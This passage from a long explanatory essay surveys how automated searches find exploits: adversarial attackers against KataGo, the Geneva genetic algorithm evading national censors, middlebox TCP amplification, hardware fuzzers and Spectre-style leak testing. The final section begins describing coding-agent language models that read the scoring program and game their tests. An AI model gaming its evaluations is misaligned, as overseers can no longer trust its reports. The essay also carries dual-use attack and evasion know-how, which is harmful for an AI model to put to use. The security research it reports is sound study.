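| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The share for the vision transformer is so large because the researchers had trained that program only briefly. With enough visits, it still played at about the level of the best humans. Its defeat suggests that convolution is not the root of the problem, and Tseng and colleagues think self-play training is a more likely cause. A program that plays only against itself gets little practice against strategies it would not use.

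The gift attack was the only new kind of exploit. KataGo gave away two stones in a position where it could normally recapture one, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position blocked the recapture. This revived one of the attacker's dead groups. The mistake is strange because KataGo had trained with that rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

Every other attack in the table is a form of the ring attack. The attackers varied the ring's size and place and the shape of the stones inside it. People hardly notice these differences and can defend against every version in the same way, but KataGo had to learn many of them separately. The new attacker was trained from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned about rings, and it still ended up using them. Wu also classed the new attacker's method and the attack on the vision transformer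 as ring attacks in a comment on *Beyond the Board*.

These experiments give a better idea of how often optimizers find exploits than any of the anecdotes about simulators. Whenever the researchers ran the method against a newly defended program, it eventually produced an attacker that won a large share of games at some superhuman setting. The search routinely found exploits but rarely found new kinds. Across all the work by the two overlapping teams, it found early passing, rings, the gift, and the standoffs that the first patch had created.

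The defences did make attacks take more compute and work less reliably. The original attacker had won 97% of games at 4,096 visits. Against the nine-round KataGo, the new attacker won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and further training had stopped helping.

### Unlimited attempts at a frozen target

The original ring attacker trained on about a million games, which would take a person playing two games a day almost 1,400 years. Losing did the attacker no harm, and each game gave it a definite result against an opponent that would keep making the same kinds of mistakes.

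The attacker needed most of those games. Before it discovered rings, it beat KataGo without look-ahead by a cruder method, surrounding a large group with many stones that KataGo could have captured but did not. It switched mainly to rings about halfway through training, but it still did poorly against opponents that looked ahead until the last tenth of its training, when it learned to set traps that closed several moves later. If the researchers had stopped halfway, their attacker would have worked only on a weakened KataGo.

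Limiting the number of attempts is a strong defence if the attacker has to learn on the real target. An attacker with a 3.5% chance of winning each game, like the one that faced ELF OpenGo, would need about 20 games to have an even chance of winning at least one. An attacker probing a live network may trip an alarm long before its 20th attempt.

But an attacker who can practise on a copy, or on a similar program, can fail in private. Pelrine beat JBXKata005 almost every time without access to its inner workings or a million games against it, using what he had learned from an attacker trained on public KataGo networks. Wang and colleagues warn that someone could develop an attack on an open program and then use it on a closed one in the same way.

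Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any attack that stayed the same took little computing. In their nine-round contest, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. If the target kept learning, an attacker would have to repeat that training, and each exploit would work only for a limited time.

KataGo learned slowly, however. Wu reported that its judgement of rings was still improving two months after he added them to its training, while a teacher can explain the danger to a novice in a few sentences. In every experiment, the researchers froze the improved program and then let the attacker train against it for as long as they could. Tseng and colleagues suggest testing a defence that updates the program while the attacker is still looking for an exploit. That would show how much the attackers' success depended on the program not changing.

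## A genetic algorithm against internet censors and network filters

The Go attackers trained against a frozen copy of their target. Researchers looking for weaknesses in the Great Firewall, which censors traffic crossing China's borders, had no copy, so they had to test candidate attacks on the live system. In *Geneva*, Bock, Hughey and colleagues (2019) did this with a genetic algorithm, a common type of evolutionary algorithm. Their program, also called Geneva, searches for ways to alter a user's network traffic so that a forbidden request gets past a censor.

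Other researchers had spent years finding such methods by hand and had published them, so we can compare the genetic algorithm's output with human work on the same problem, which none of the earlier cases allowed.

### How a filter follows a connection

Internet traffic travels in packets. Under TCP, the set of rules that most web connections follow, two computers first exchange three short packets in a handshake. They then number every byte they send, so that the receiver can put the data in order and detect gaps.

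Most of the Great Firewall's censorship equipment examines copies of packets and does not sit in their path. When it detects a forbidden word, it sends forged packets that make the computers at both ends drop the connection. Because a request may be spread over several packets, the filter keeps a record of each connection, including which byte should come next. It tracks so many connections that it has to take shortcuts, and it lets through packets that it can't match to a record.

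An evasion strategy makes the filter's record of a connection disagree with the server's. Suppose both expect byte 1 next, and the user's computer sends 100 bytes of junk with a wrong checksum, the number that receivers use to detect damaged packets. The server discards the junk because the checksum is wrong, but the Chinese filter, which did not verify checksums, counts it and expects byte 101 next. When the real request arrives, starting at byte 1, the filter ignores it as out of place and the server accepts it.

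### Four actions and a score

The team let the search do four things to a packet: drop it, duplicate it, split it, or alter a field in its header, the part that holds addresses and other control information. This was a compromise between changing random bits, which would eventually produce almost any trick but take far too long, and combining published tricks, which would be quick but might only rediscover what people already knew. Each candidate combined several of the four actions with a rule for which packets to apply them to. Geneva resembles the fuzzers that search software and processors, except that it evolves small programs that transform traffic instead of changing the inputs directly.

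Geneva scored each candidate by making a forbidden request through the censor. The candidate gained points if the connection finished properly and lost many if the censor interfered. About 2.8% of forbidden requests got past the Great Firewall without help, so the program tested each candidate twice and kept the lower score. If the censor's misses were independent, a useless candidate would pass both tests about once in 1,300 tries.

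A candidate also lost points if its rule never matched a packet. The team penalized extra packets and unnecessary actions only in candidates that worked, so that the search could explore complicated strategies first and simplify them later.

The score gave the search some credit for partial progress, unlike Thompson's early pass-or-fail scoring. Early generations settled on rules that matched the right packets, and later ones stopped breaking the connection. The search began to find changes that got past the censor only after both of these steps. According to the Geneva project's website, the score is the key to the program's success because it steers the search away from strategies that damage the connection.

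A comparison with random guessing supports this. The team generated random strategies and found none that worked until they supplied suitable rules by hand. Even then, they found one in 100,000 tries, while Geneva found working strategies in runs of at most 10,000 candidates.

### Thirty of thirty-six known methods

Censors change, so the team could not fairly test old methods on live systems. They built 11 mock censors that imitated behaviour described in earlier papers. Geneva evaded all of them, and within hours it produced 30 of the 36 evasion methods that three research groups had published between 2013 and 2017.

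The other six methods required abilities that the team had left out, such as rewriting the web request itself or pausing for 40 to 240 seconds, which would have made training much slower. Geneva therefore found every known method that its four actions could express. Bock and colleagues thought that people could easily add the missing abilities, but the search could not add them itself.

The score of 30 out of 36 somewhat overstates the result, because the team built the mock censors from papers on evasion, which had already described their weaknesses. The team also knew the published methods and checked how many of them the four actions could express. Still, the search found every method that the four actions could express, without being shown any of the combinations.

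In the live tests in China, Geneva found eight distinct ways to exploit the censor's weaknesses. The team counted five as new, so people had already found the other three. This fraction and the share of previously known methods that Geneva rediscovered come from different targets and count slightly different things, so they can't be used to estimate how many methods remain undiscovered. They do suggest that Geneva found a larger share of the methods people knew than people had found of the methods Geneva could find.

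### Results in China, India and Kazakhstan

Over 16 days, the team ran 27 searches against the Great Firewall, and 23 succeeded. In the four that failed, the team had heavily restricted the header fields Geneva could use, to push it towards unfamiliar strategies. A typical run took four to eight hours.

Some conditions made the search easier. After the Great Firewall detects a forbidden request, it blocks new connections between that user and that website for about 90 seconds. The team avoided this delay by choosing from nearly 8,000 websites, so failed attempts barely slowed the search. A filter that lets through whatever it can't interpret is also an easier target than one that blocks by default.

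The team sorted the strategies into species, subspecies and variants. A species is defined by the weakness it exploits, so repairing that weakness would stop every strategy in the species. A subspecies is a distinct way of exploiting the weakness, and variants differ only in details. In China, Geneva found four species, eight subspecies and 21 variants:

| Species | What the strategy does | Best success rate |
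|---|---|---|
| Desynchronization | Makes the filter lose its place in the connection | 98% |
| Teardown | Makes the filter record the connection as closed | 96% |
| Segmentation | Splits the request in a way the filter handles badly | 98% |
| Hybrid | Triggers the filter's recovery routine and exploits a second flaw in it | 53% |

The team counted two species as altogether new, and its descriptions suggest that these are the last two.

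Censorship in India and Kazakhstan was easier to evade. Geneva found two species that worked against the Indian internet provider Airtel, both of which the team believed were previously unknown. In Kazakhstan, where the government had begun intercepting encrypted connections to social media sites in July 2019, Geneva found three species within four hours. One was a trick that people had devised to evade the Great Firewall, against which it no longer worked.

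### What people learned from the strategies

Geneva's output was a list of actions with no explanation. To find out why a strategy worked, the researchers removed, altered and reordered its actions and watched what changed.

This led the team to correct other researchers' theory that after a forged closing packet, the Great Firewall would recover its place from the next packet and go on censoring. If so, Geneva's best teardown strategies should have failed, but they worked more than 90% of the time. The team concluded that the filter recovers this way only if the forged packet arrives before the handshake is complete, and then only about half the time.

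The team was less able to explain why segmentation works. The forbidden word stayed whole in one of the pieces, so splitting the request did not work by cutting the word in two. "Frankly, we do not yet fully understand why these strategies work," they wrote. They thought a person would have found such a strategy very hard to develop, because it exploits several previously unknown behaviours at once. *Paper summary*, a post on a forum about internet censorship, agrees that manual analysis probably would not have found some of the new methods. Nobody has tested this by giving human experts the same access and asking them to try.

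Geneva also triggered bugs in the team's own tools. During the laboratory runs, it set off nine in Scapy, a program for building packets, and one each in two other tools.

### How new the evasion methods were

Most of the new strategies are level 2 finds. In 1998 Ptacek and Newsham argued that no monitoring system could perfectly reproduce how every receiving computer would interpret a stream of packets. Geneva's strategies exploit such differences between the monitor's interpretation and the receiver's. In 2001 Handley, Paxson and Kreibich described a defence that places a device in the traffic's path to remove ambiguities before the packets reach the monitor or the server. This would probably have stopped the junk-packet strategies, but equipment that only examines copies of the packets can't remove the ambiguities.

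Level 2 seems the best description of the two new species Geneva found in China, because it was already well known that a censor can misread traffic that the server reads correctly. They would be at level 3 if each of the team's species, which are narrower classes, counted as a class of its own. Segmentation is the least certain case, because nobody fully understands the strategy, which makes it hard to say which existing defence would have stopped it.

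### Later searches and fixed strategies

Censors can repair the flaws, so the team tested whether Geneva could recover from an update. They started it with copies of a strategy that no longer worked in China, and new working strategies appeared after four generations. They also noted that a censor could look for the unusual packets the search produces, or deliberately feed it false results. KataGo could use neither defence, because it had no way to detect that an attacker was training against it.

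In *Come as You Are*, Bock, Hughey and colleagues (2020) moved the search from the user's computer to the website's server. This helps people who can't safely install anti-censorship software or don't know they need it. *Come as You Are* reports 11 strategies from tests in four countries, and the researchers knew of no earlier method that worked entirely from the server. They also learned from follow-up experiments that China runs separate censorship software, with separate bugs, for each protocol it censors.

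*One-Prompt Censorship Evasion via Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) describes FlowPaint, a generative model trained partly on traffic that Geneva's strategies had altered, and compares it with one of Geneva's successful strategies on three test censors. Both evaded the first two, but Geneva's strategy failed against the third because its duplicated and malformed packets triggered the blocking rules. This shows that a strategy evolved for one censor may fail on another, but not whether a new search against the third censor would have led Geneva to a different strategy.

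Automated evasion can work without searching for new methods. *Towards Automated DNS Censorship Circumvention* (Lange, Niere and Somorovsky, 2026) presents a tool that tries a set of known techniques until one works. It targets censorship of DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and it found working techniques in China and Iran.

### Why TCP seemed safe from amplification

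In 2021 some of the same researchers used Geneva to look for a different weakness in the same kind of equipment. In a reflected amplification attack, an attacker sends a request to a third computer with the victim's address forged as the sender, so the reply goes to the victim. If the reply is 50 times as large as the request, the attacker can flood the victim with 50 times as much data as they send, without revealing their own address.

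Nearly all such attacks had used UDP, a simpler protocol without a handshake. In TCP, the server's first reply contains a random number that the other side must acknowledge before the server accepts a request. If an attacker forges the victim's address, the reply goes to the victim, so the attacker never sees the number and has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of guessing it. The victim's computer also normally rejects the unexpected reply, which ends the connection. Earlier researchers had therefore assumed that attackers could exploit only the opening step of the handshake, which usually gives little amplification.

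Bock, Alaraj and colleagues (2021), in *Weaponizing Middleboxes for TCP Reflected Amplification*, got round this by looking for replies from middleboxes, devices that inspect or filter traffic between two computers. Traffic in the two directions often takes different routes, so a filter may see only one side of a connection. Manufacturers therefore design many filters to work without seeing a complete handshake. Many also answer a forbidden request with a web page saying that the site is blocked, which can be much larger than the request. An attacker who imitates one side of a connection may be able to make the filter send that page to a victim who didn't request it.

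### Scoring the size of the reply

The researchers kept Geneva's packet actions but changed its starting traffic and its score. The obvious score was bytes received divided by bytes sent. With this score, the search sometimes collected many small handshake packets from ordinary servers, which raised the score without involving a filter. This was a mild case of reward hacking, and the researchers fixed it by counting only packets that carried content, such as part of a block page.

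They ran the search against 184 filters around the world, for about 25 minutes each. It got a response from 178 of them, and 169 sent back more data than they received. For 17 filters, the reply was more than 100 times as large as the request, and the highest ratio was 7,455. The team grouped the results into five basic methods and five modifications that increased the amplification from some filters.

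One surprising modification changed a routine packet setting and made one filter send many more copies of its block page, although the packets already reached their destination without the change. The researchers tried every value of the setting and found that the number of copies rose linearly with it. They concluded that a routing error was sending the packets in a loop past the filter, triggering it each time. They could not explain another modification, which made seven more filters respond, but only about a quarter of the time.

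### Scanning the whole internet

In April 2020, the researchers scanned every address in IPv4, the older and still widely used internet address system, 35 times. They found 386,187 addresses that returned at least 100 times as much data as they received. Of these, 97,079 returned more than 557 times as much, the factor for a well-known UDP attack that uses time servers. 192 addresses returned more than 51,000 times as much, the factor for the method used in a record attack on the software site GitHub in 2018.

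These counts of addresses overstate the number of faulty devices, because a single national filter can respond for every address in its country. The team estimated that filters accounted for about 83% of the top million responding addresses. A direct test confirmed this for 37%, and the researchers inferred most of the rest from block pages that matched Saudi Arabia's.

Some addresses kept sending data long after a single trigger, in one case for about six days. The researchers traced this to two causes. Some packets appeared to be caught in routing loops that never discarded them. In other cases, filters sent more data whenever the victim's computer rejected a packet, so the victim's normal response kept the attack going. This answered a question other researchers had left open in 2014, when they noticed similar behaviour in UDP attacks.

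The amplification factor does not measure how much damage an attacker could do, since a filter on a slow connection can't send much data even if its factor is large. Bock, Alaraj and colleagues write in their online account that they did not measure the maximum traffic because that would have meant overloading other people's networks. The Great Firewall amplified traffic only about 1.5 times, and Saudi Arabia's filters about 20 times.

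An independent scan by Shadowserver in April 2022 found that the weakness was still widespread. Its report, *Over 18.8 million IPs vulnerable to Middlebox TCP reflection DDoS attacks* (2022), gives median amplification factors of 6 and 9 for the two methods tested, far below the extreme cases. Akamai's *TCP Middlebox Reflection* reports that attackers had begun using the technique by then, and describes attacks on banks, games companies and others that reached 11 gigabits per second. In a thesis, Souza (2025) tested the method on commercial firewalls, scanned Brazilian addresses for vulnerable devices and called the threat still underexplored.

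### Who had the new idea

By the test used here, the amplification attack is a level 2 find, though it comes closer to level 3 than the evasion strategies do. Its discoverers called it the first reflected TCP attack to go beyond the opening packet, and experts had thought such attacks practically impossible. But reflection with forged addresses was already a familiar class of attack. Networks can stop both the old and new versions by refusing to send out packets with forged addresses, though many still don't. Akamai called the attack new but "not incredibly unique", and recommended defences that already existed.

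Someone who drew the classes more narrowly could reasonably call it level 3. Even then, people would deserve most of the credit for the new idea. The researchers decided to target filters instead of servers, and they realised that equipment designed to cope with missing packets might respond to a connection that had never existed. They also supplied the forbidden request that the search started from and chose the size of the reply as the score. Geneva had been evolving strategies against filters since 2019 without producing an amplification attack, because its score measured only whether a request got through.

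The flaws would still have been hard to find by hand. They were in particular products, not in TCP itself, so nobody could have found them by studying the protocol. There were too many kinds of filter for the team to buy, and the equipment that governments use is usually not for sale. Geneva could search without a description of a filter's rules, which Schneier had thought would be required, because it could send packets to each of the 184 filters and measure what came back.

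## Fuzzers and learning programs that search software and processors

Geneva found amplification attacks only after its makers changed the score to reward them. Fuzzers, which test software or hardware on huge numbers of generated inputs, have a similar limit. Companies run them continuously, so there are unusually good figures on how many flaws they find and how quickly new ones become scarce.

### How a fuzzer works

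The earliest fuzzers, in 1990, fed random input to Unix programs and treated a crash or a hang as a fault. Random input rarely gets far. A program that reads PDF files, for example, rejects almost anything that does not begin like a PDF. Modern fuzzers do better by recording which parts of the program each input reaches. Abarajithan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 52 fuzzers for hardware, explain the method with a software example, the fuzzer AFL++ testing a PDF reader:

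1. AFL++ picks a file from a small collection of PDFs.
2. It changes some of the file's bytes and opens the result in the reader.
3. Extra code inside the reader records which jumps between pieces of the program the file caused, and roughly how often.
4. If the file caused a jump that no earlier file had, or caused a known one a different number of times, AFL++ adds it to the collection.
5. It picks another file and starts again.

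This is close to an evolutionary algorithm whose objective is to reach new code, and rewarding partial progress makes a large difference. Suppose a flaw lies behind a check for four particular bytes. A random guess gets all four right about once in 4.3 billion tries. But if the program checks the bytes one at a time, each correct byte leads to new code, and the fuzzer keeps the file. It then needs about 256 tries per byte, or roughly 1,000 in all, plus any spent on other parts of the file.

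The fuzzer also needs an oracle, which is a way to detect when the code it reaches does something wrong. Many memory errors do not cause a crash, so engineers add sanitizers, which are checks that stop the program as soon as it makes an error such as writing past the end of a buffer. Errors that nothing checks for still go unnoticed, as Abarajithan and colleagues point out about hardware.

### What OSS-Fuzz has found

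Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source software, in 2016. By May 2025, according to the project page, it had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects, or about four vulnerabilities a day. Kilian and Ingram (2026) point out in *From Finding to Fixing* that every find makes work for the volunteers and companies that maintain the software.

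Machine search finds previously unknown flaws every day, but the kinds of flaw are much less surprising. OSS-Fuzz reports crashes, sanitizer findings, programs that take too long and programs that run out of memory. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021) examined 23,907 of these bugs in 316 projects. Many could make a program unavailable but did not directly threaten the secrecy or integrity of its data. Few received an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, and most of those that did were memory corruption, a problem programmers have worked on for decades. A crash could still come from a mechanism nobody had described, but these bugs are overwhelmingly level 2.

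Fuzzers also miss flaws that their oracles could detect. In 2023 attackers exploited a buffer overflow in libwebp, an image library used by Chrome and Safari. A sanitizer can detect such an overflow, but according to SRLabs' *Advanced fuzzing unmasks elusive vulnerabilities*, Google's fuzzers, including OSS-Fuzz, had missed it. They had apparently never produced an input that triggered it.

Such gaps exist partly because OSS-Fuzz can test only the code that its fuzz targets call. Fuzz targets are small programs that pass the generated input to one part of the software, and until recently people wrote all of them. The Hacker News (2024) reports that Google had language models write more, which let OSS-Fuzz test another 370,000 lines of code in 272 projects. This exposed another write past the end of a memory buffer, in the encryption library OpenSSL, that had probably been there for two decades.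 Google said that the existing human-written targets could not have found it.

### Zenbleed and an oracle that needs no specification

Processors are harder to fuzz than software. A crash may be the correct result of a random program, so it isn't evidence of a fault, and an outsider can't record which parts of a chip a program uses. In 2023, Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher at Google, found a way around both problems. He guided the search with the processor's performance counters, which count internal events. To detect faults, he ran each random program both in its original form and with extra instructions that limited how far the processor could overlap or reorder its work. Both versions should give the same answer, so any difference suggests a fault in the processor.

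This oracle does not need a description of the fault or of what the program should compute. Ormandy used it to find a flaw in AMD's Zen 2 processors, described in *Zenbleed*. These chips keep the values they are working on in registers, which draw their storage from a shared pool. To clear the upper half of a large register, the processor marks it as zero and returns the storage to the pool. Sometimes it does this early, based on a guess about what the program will do next. If the guess is wrong, the processor removes the zero mark, but by then the storage may hold another program's data. Ormandy could read about 30 kb a second per core, enough to pick up passwords as people logged in.

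Zenbleed is the hardware equivalent of a "use-after-free", a common software flaw in which a program keeps using memory it has released. The chips' existing defences did not stop it, and AMD had to issue an update. But the remedy for this class of flaw was already well known, which is to avoid reusing storage while anything can still refer to it. Zenbleed is therefore a level 2 find, though a more surprising one than another browser overflow.

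Chip makers fuzz their own products extensively but had missed the bug Ormandy found. He attributes his success to the new feedback and the new oracle, and perhaps to having no background in electrical engineering.

### Memory disturbance and cache timing

Memory chips store bits as electric charge in tightly packed rows. A program that reads the same rows often enough can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows until some bits flip. Researchers disclosed this problem, called Rowhammer, in 2014 (The Hacker News, 2021). Manufacturers responded by building a defence into the chips called Target Row Refresh, which is meant to detect the rows under attack and recharge their neighbours before bits flip.

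The makers kept the details of the mitigation secret, so researchers at VUSec, a security group in Amsterdam, and ETH Zurich reverse-engineered it. They used a programmable chip to act as the part of a computer that controls its memory, and reported that "once you understand the mitigation the bit flips start to pour".

Jattke, van der Veen and colleagues then noticed in *BLACKSMITH* (2022) that every published attack read its rows at a uniform rate, and that the defence took advantage of this. They built a fuzzer that varied how often, when and how intensively it read each row, and checked for flipped bits to tell whether a pattern worked. It found working patterns for all 40 of the DDR4 memory modules they tested, 2.6 times as many modules as the best earlier method.

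Jattke and colleagues call the non-uniform patterns a new class. The deployed defence failed to stop these patterns, which gives the claim some support under the test for novelty used so far. But the physical mechanism had been public for eight years, and a defence that prevented the disturbance itself would stop both uniform and non-uniform patterns, so Level 2 seems the better description. People also came up with the idea behind the search, although they could hardly have worked through the enormous number of possible patterns by hand. Jattke's later dissertation describes bypassing the defences in newer DDR5 memory on every SK Hynix device tested. That work also began with people working out how the defence operated.

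AutoCAT applies reinforcement learning to the cache, a small memory that holds recently used data. Reading from the cache is faster than reading from main memory, so a program that shares a cache with another can time its own reads to infer which data the other program used.

AutoCAT trains an attacker to do this in a simulated cache. According to *Efficient RL-based Cache Vulnerability Exploration by Penalizing Useless Agent Actions* (2025), it was the first framework to use reinforcement learning for this purpose. At each step the attacker can time a read, remove an item from the cache, let the victim run, or guess which address the victim used. A guess ends the episode and earns a reward if it is correct. Researchers don't have to supply a method of attack or explain how the cache decides what to discard.

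AutoCAT rediscovered known attacks and found a faster variant, StealthyStreamline, that also evades a kind of detector based on performance counters. Cache-timing attacks were already an established class, so this is level 2. The attacker could earn the reward only by identifying the victim's address, which fixed the type of result in advance. The 2025 paper tries to make training more efficient by penalizing actions that cannot help.

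### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018, several groups of researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, which affected most of the world's computers. No fuzzer had found them. Jann Horn of Google discovered both, and Paul Kocher, who had published the timing attack in 1996, was among the others who independently found Spectre.

Both attacks exploit the way processors work ahead. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions will come next and starts on them before the prediction is confirmed. It may also start using data before checking that the program is allowed to read it. If the work turns out to be unwanted, the processor discards the results, but the work may already have brought data into the cache. An attacker can therefore make the processor briefly use a secret, then work out the secret by timing memory accesses to find which data is in the cache.

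Processors had worked ahead like this for more than twenty years, and their makers had tested them heavily throughout. Ordinary tests could not reveal the problem because every program still gave the right answer. *SoK: ARCUS* (2026), another review of hardware fuzzing, describes such behaviour as a legitimate design choice that becomes a vulnerability only when someone exploits it. Even now, the most common oracle in the survey by Abarajithan and colleagues, used by 21 of the 52 fuzzers, compares a design with a model of its expected behaviour. If the model covers only documented results, this comparison can miss a leak that doesn't change them.

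Spectre arguably belongs at level 3. Cryptographic programmers already protected secrets from timing attacks by making sure that no secret affected which instructions ran or which addresses they used. This did not reliably stop Spectre, because an attacker could make the processor start on instructions that the program would never have reached. Experts already knew that processors guess which instructions come next and that caches leak information. People contributed the idea that the work a processor discards after a wrong guess might matter. In the Stanford lecture *Testing for Vulnerabilities*, Williamson (2023) gives Spectre and Meltdown as examples of people thinking of a new property to test.

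### Testing a processor against a contract

Several early tools for detecting these leaks looked only for known types. *Revizor* (Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues, 2021) examined more generally whether a processor leaks more than a stated contract allows. A contract might allow an observer to learn which memory addresses a program normally reads, but nothing about work that the processor discards.

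Revizor runs a random program P on two different inputs, D and D′, and records the traces that each run leaves in the cache. A processor keeps the contract if, for every program, every pair of inputs and every starting state C of the processor,

if Contract(P, D) = Contract(P, D′), then Trace(P, D, C) = Trace(P, D′, C)

Suppose a program always reads address 110 and contains a second read, at 220 or 230 depending on a secret, that it should skip. Under the contract, each run exposes only 110, so two runs with different secrets should look identical. If the processor wrongly starts the second read, the cache shows 110 and 220 in one run and 110 and 230 in the other, which reveals the secret and breaks the contract. Revizor can detect this without a model of the processor's internal design or a list of known attacks.

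The team tested Intel processors against a series of contracts. Under a strict one, Revizor found a form of Spectre within minutes. The team then loosened the contract to permit that leak, and the next violation was a different form of Spectre. When they permitted that as well, Revizor found a new, minor variant. With other settings, it found two more known types of leak. On average, it took less than two hours to find each known leak on an ordinary desktop computer. The search was quick because each such leak appears in many different programs, and Revizor had to find only one of those programs.

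A search like this might have found Spectre first. Cryptographic programmers had long assumed something close to the strict contract about processors, so someone could have written it down years before 2018. A fuzzer might then have made a level 3 find in an afternoon. This is some of the best support that hardware offers for the claim about non-human attackers, but the case is hypothetical, and Revizor's designers had hindsight. They steered the search towards instruction patterns they expected to cause speculative leaks, and they measured the cache because they knew the traces would be there. Revizor would miss a leak that left no trace in what it measured.

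In *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak*, Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2025) extended Revizor to test the barriers between programs, operating systems and virtual machines (the simulated computers that let cloud customers share hardware). They ran almost 30 million random programs on six Intel and AMD processors over 88 machine-days. Revizor found all six known leaks that their setup could have revealed and four new ones, an average of one new leak per 22 machine-days.

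The most serious new leak let one virtual machine read, one bit at a time, data that another had recently used. AMD developed fixes for this leak and for one from the operating system to ordinary programs. It did not fix the other two because the exposed information was not sensitive, although both contradicted its claim that its processors were immune to that type of leak. All four seem to be level 2 finds, since researchers had already described leaks across these barriers. This is less certain for the most serious leak, because the team did not know its root cause when they wrote the paper.

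Researchers are also using the method earlier in chip design. *AMuLeT* (2025) uses it in a simulator to test proposed defences against speculative leaks before anyone builds the chip.

### Estimating what a fuzzer has left to find

If a fuzzer runs for a week without finding a flaw, the software may be sound, or the fuzzer may find one in the next hour. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) estimates the odds with a method borrowed from ecologists, who need to estimate how many species a survey missed.

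If an ecologist traps 100 beetles and two of the species appear only once, the chance that the next beetle belongs to a new species is about 2 in 100. To see why, pick any of the 100 beetles and imagine that it had arrived last. It would have been a new species at that point only if it was the sole member of its species, which is true of two beetles out of the 100. This is the Good-Turing estimate:

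chance that the next one is new ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of samples and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. If kind i turns up with probability pᵢ on each try, the chance that the nth sample is a new kind is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ over all kinds. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once in n samples is the sum of npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, or n times that chance.

For a fuzzer, each input is a beetle and each path through the program is a species. Böhme ran AFL, the predecessor of AFL++, on an image library that many browsers use:

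| Time | Inputs tried | Paths seen once | Chance that the next input is new | Inputs per new path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 0.0007% | 142,000 |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 0.00008% | 1.3 million |

At 12 hours, a new path would take about a minute and a half to find. By 24 hours it would take 15 minutes.

The fuzzer found no crashes during the week. The Good-Turing estimate is still useful because an input that triggers an undiscovered crash would also count as something new. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that when no error has appeared, the estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose one.

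Estimating the total number of paths is harder. Böhme used a formula that adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number already found, where f₂ is the number of paths seen exactly twice. This gave about 6,400 paths at 12 hours and about 5,200 at 24 hours. By the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392, so the 24-hour estimate was too low and the 12-hour estimate was probably too high. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) examines how reliable such estimates are.

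Both estimates apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate and faults its oracle can detect, so an estimated risk near zero does not rule out a silent data leak.

### Why each new flaw costs more

*Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) studied how the number of flaws found grows with computing power, using data from almost 300 programs and two popular fuzzers, AFL and LibFuzzer. Doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same flaws. With 512 machines, LibFuzzer could find in under a minute what one machine had found in five hours and forty minutes. But each additional flaw found in the same time required multiplying the number of machines by a constant factor.

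This happens when some flaws are far easier to trigger than others. Suppose one input in 1,000 triggers the easiest flaw, one in 2,000 triggers the next, one in 4,000 the one after that, and so on. A million inputs will typically find about ten flaws, but finding about twenty takes a billion inputs, a thousand times as many.

Böhme and Falk give a hypothetical example in which Google fuzzes its software on 25,000 machines until it stops finding anything, then uses 2.5 million machines for a month and finds five more critical bugs. Once Google has fixed those, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need about 250 million machines to find another five in a month.

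The result is less solid for security flaws than for code coverage. The experiment that counted vulnerabilities had only 25, all known in advance. Böhme and Falk also estimated how hundreds of machines would perform by dividing the times recorded in single runs, as if the machines could share everything instantly, so real machines would do worse. For three of the six programs they tested with AFL, even exponential growth in machines did not produce steady growth in new paths. On the other hand, one program showed a sudden jump in coverage late in a long run, and the pattern would not hold at all if the remaining flaws were equally easy to trigger.

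This helps to explain how OSS-Fuzz can find several vulnerabilities a day while individual searches stop finding new ones. It keeps adding projects, and programmers keep writing new code. An attacker can therefore expect to find flaws in software that nobody has fuzzed or that has changed recently. Even a rich attacker would find few new flaws for the money by running the same kind of fuzzer against a program that its defenders have fuzzed for years. Anyone can easily rediscover old flaws that the owner has not fixed.

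### How a better search changes the odds

Böhme and Falk's result applies to fuzzers whose method stays the same. AFL and LibFuzzer already learn a little during a run, since they keep inputs that reach new code, but the computing power they needed to find more flaws still rose steeply. Avoiding that rise takes a bigger change in method, one that makes rare flaws common. For example, random changes to bytes almost never produce a valid computer program, but a fuzzer that follows a programming language's grammar can produce one on nearly every try. Böhme and Falk quote a security researcher who said that better ways of changing inputs and better feedback could cut the computing power needed by orders of magnitude. The requirement would then start rising again for the improved fuzzer, so the improvements would have to continue.

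People have so far supplied most of the ideas that guide these searches, including Ormandy's performance counters and the non-uniform patterns in Blacksmith. Learning from past finds helps, but tends to lead to similar bugs. *SimFuzz* (2026) starts from test programs that had triggered bugs in earlier processors. It found 14 previously unknown bugs and showed that different processors often share the same underlying mistakes.

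Newer systems automate some of the work that people did in the earlier cases. *ProcReverser* (2026) uses several cooperating agents to work out a processor's hidden design, and *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (2026) uses language models to look for leaks such as cache timing. In software, Project Zero's *Fuzzers vs. AI* compared two of Google's tools on Chrome's JavaScript engine over six months. A language-model tool found 45 vulnerabilities and a fuzzer found 37. The two sets overlapped by somewhere between 25% and 60%, so each tool found flaws the other missed.

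Better inputs only help a search find more of the faults that its oracle can already detect. To find something like Spectre before people do, a search would need either an oracle general enough to cover it, as Revizor's contracts might have been, or a way to propose new properties to test.

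## Language models that cheated on the tests used to score them

Unlike a fuzzer, a language model often has information about what a test is for, because it was trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including software, manuals and forum posts about getting round a failing test. As a coding agent, it can run commands, open files and write out its reasoning before it acts. If one of those files contains the program that will score its work, it can read the program and look for an easy way to pass.

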